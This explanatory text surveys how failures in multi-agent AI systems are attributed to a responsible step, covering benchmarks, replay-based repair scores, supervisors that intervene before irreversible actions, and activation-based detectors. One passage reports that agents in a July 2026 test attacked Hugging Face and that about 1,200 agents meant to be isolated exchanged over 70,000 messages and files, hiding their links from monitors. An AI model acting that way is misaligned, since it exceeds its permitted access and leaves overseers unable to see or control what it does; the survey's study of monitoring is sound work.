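*TRAIL* (2025) introduced the TRAIL benchmark, in which people marked all the errors they found in each run. The tasks involve answering research questions and repairing software, and a debugging model has to give the type and location of each error. *CatchBench* (2026) counts 841 errors in TRAIL's 148 runs, an average of between five and six per run. Naagarajan and Streif found more than one marked location in 81% of the runs they examined. Choosing a single responsible step from such a run involves judgement, so *Rethinking Failure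 Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps several experts' differing answers and their reasons.

The labelled step may also come well after the first fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failures of agent teams and found that faults mostly entered early, often before the step that human annotators had called decisive. In most runs, the log already contained evidence that agents could have used to stop the failure, but none did. Agents detected a problem in a third of the runs but never removed the faulty information. AI tools annotated the runs for this study, so people still need to check these proportions.

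### When the last step is the answer

Naagarajan and Streif tested how well failures can be traced without reading the log. They used simulated customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, where a program can check the final state of a database to determine whether the agent succeeded. For a harmful action, they define the decisive step as the one after which the goal can no longer be reached, and they find it by replaying the run. But often the agent stops before finishing, while the goal is still reachable. No step is decisive in that case, so by convention they label the point where the agent stopped.

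Most of the failures were of this sort. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failed runs by Llama 3.1 8B. A rule that always named the last step was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time on three of the five test sets. The same rule did little better than guessing on the failures with a confirmed step. The effect is weaker in Who&When, but always naming the last step still gives 12% accuracy on the hand-designed team, compared with 8.8% for the best result in the original study.

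GPT-4o did worse than the last-step rule on those three test sets because it tended to name an early cause. Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion weights, did the same. Its accuracy on one airline set rose from 41% to 85% once Naagarajan and Streif told it that giving up counted as the decisive step. Most of its apparent errors had come from using a different definition of that step.

Other benchmarks define the responsible step differently. *SearchAuditor* (2026) defines it as the step that set the run on the wrong path, even if an agent could still have corrected the run later. In the chair example, this is step 2, when the searcher reports the old price. By Naagarajan and Streif's definition, it is step 5, when the planner submits a request that nobody can change. A score for finding the responsible step means little unless the benchmark states which definition it uses.

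### Replaying a run with one changed step

Replay can test a diagnosis without a label. Chowdhury and D'Souza suggested interventions of this kind for pipelines of vision modules. Agents complicate replay because the same agent may act differently each time. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) points out that a full rerun can diverge for reasons unrelated to the change under test. A rerun can also succeed without any change. In one of the seven set-ups in *MASIF* (2026), where a team of agents solved maths problems, continuing from the original, uncorrected step rescued 42.1% of failed runs, and corrections brought no clear further benefit. Corrections did help substantially in four other set-ups.

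Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, therefore subtract the success rate of an unchanged replay:

repair score = success rate after the change − success rate when replaying the original action

The agents work alone in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock. A program restores the exact state before a chosen step and lets the original agent continue from there, five times after carrying out a replacement action and five times without it. The diagnosing model sees the whole failed run, which averages 66 steps, and may change only one action.

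On 62 failures, Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 percentage points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at 32.3. Between them were Kimi K3, Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol, GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Fable 5.1. The ranking is not dependable, because no difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. At its highest setting, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 47.4.

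In one failed run of 44 steps, an agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation for late deliveries. The run shows how several diagnoses can work.

| Step changed | Replacement | Chosen by | Successes after the change | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | look up a certain order | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 34 | look up a different order | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
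| 42 | refund a different amount | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 43 | send a better email | the other nine models | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Changes at steps 34 and 43 both helped, while the change at step 42 made matters worse. Some benchmarks, including the one in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), also report accuracy with a tolerance of a few steps. If the label were step 43, step 42 would count as correct with a tolerance of one step, even though the repair proposed there never worked.

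A repair can succeed without explaining the failure. To fix an email, the diagnosing model may have to work out what the email should say, which is part of the agent's job. In the chair example, a capable model could save the run by submitting €2,400 in step 5 without noticing the old price list. Canale and Soulis say explicitly that they measure whether an intervention works, not where the failure originated, but the origin matters more to an operator who wants the next run to succeed.

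Five of the 62 failures were too hard for all the models, perhaps because they combined several independent mistakes. Canale and Soulis tested only one simulated workplace, and 41 of the failures came from a single small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Outside a simulation, it can be impossible to restore the earlier state, for example after an agent has emailed a real customer.

### Watching a run before it fails

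In these replays, the diagnosing model knew that the run had failed. Canale and Soulis also had five models supervise runs without knowing how the runs would end. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could let the action proceed or replace it, but could intervene only once per run.

All five intervened on at least 59 of the 62 runs that were heading for failure, and between one and eight times on the 25 runs heading for success. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, caught 59 failures and raised two false alarms. If only 5% of runs failed, Gemini's rates would still produce more false alarms than justified ones, though a false-alarm rate estimated from 25 successful runs is very rough.

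A model could recognise a failing run without identifying where to intervene. GPT-6.1 Sol intervened on all 62 failing runs, but its repair score was 30.6, compared with 45.2 when it could study the same runs afterwards. It often intervened early by making the agent read a document or an order, but the agent could still repeat its mistake. The other three models that Canale and Soulis tested both during and after runs showed no significant difference between the two.

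Naagarajan and Streif tried to detect failures from the activations of the agent's own network, using successful runs as the trusted set. For Llama 3.1 8B, the distance from normal activations gave an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.716 for counting the steps in a run. Mistral Small, used as a judge, classified 99% of the runs as failures. The newer supervisors in *ReplayRCA* distinguished failed runs from successful ones far better, but they worked on different tasks, where most runs failed. If 5% of runs failed and the threshold flagged 10% of successful runs, only a quarter of the activation detector's alarms would be real. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend the detector for deciding which runs people should review first.

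### Messages missing from the diagram

All these methods depend on knowing which agents could have influenced one another. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) observes that existing methods for diagnosing agent teams rely mainly on logs and do not explicitly include the pattern of communication. An engineer could add that pattern from the system's design, but the agents' actual communication may differ from the design.

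In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A monitor that treated each agent as an independent part would have modelled the system's structure incorrectly, even if it judged the individual runs well.

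Such an error can mislead a diagnosis in several ways. If one agent copies another, their agreement doesn't show that either is right, as when the fusion module copied the camera's mistake. When both fail, a monitor that assumes isolation looks for two faults instead of one, as with the two level gauges that shared a weak power supply. Replay can also mislead if an engineer changes one agent's step and reruns only that agent, because the other agents' messages stay the same even though they might have answered differently.

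*When Only the Final Text Survives* proposes having agents generate text in a way that lets an auditor later recover which agent wrote what. This could expose an undeclared link between two agents, for instance if a passage written by one turned up in the other's answer. It would help less if the second agent had paraphrased the message.
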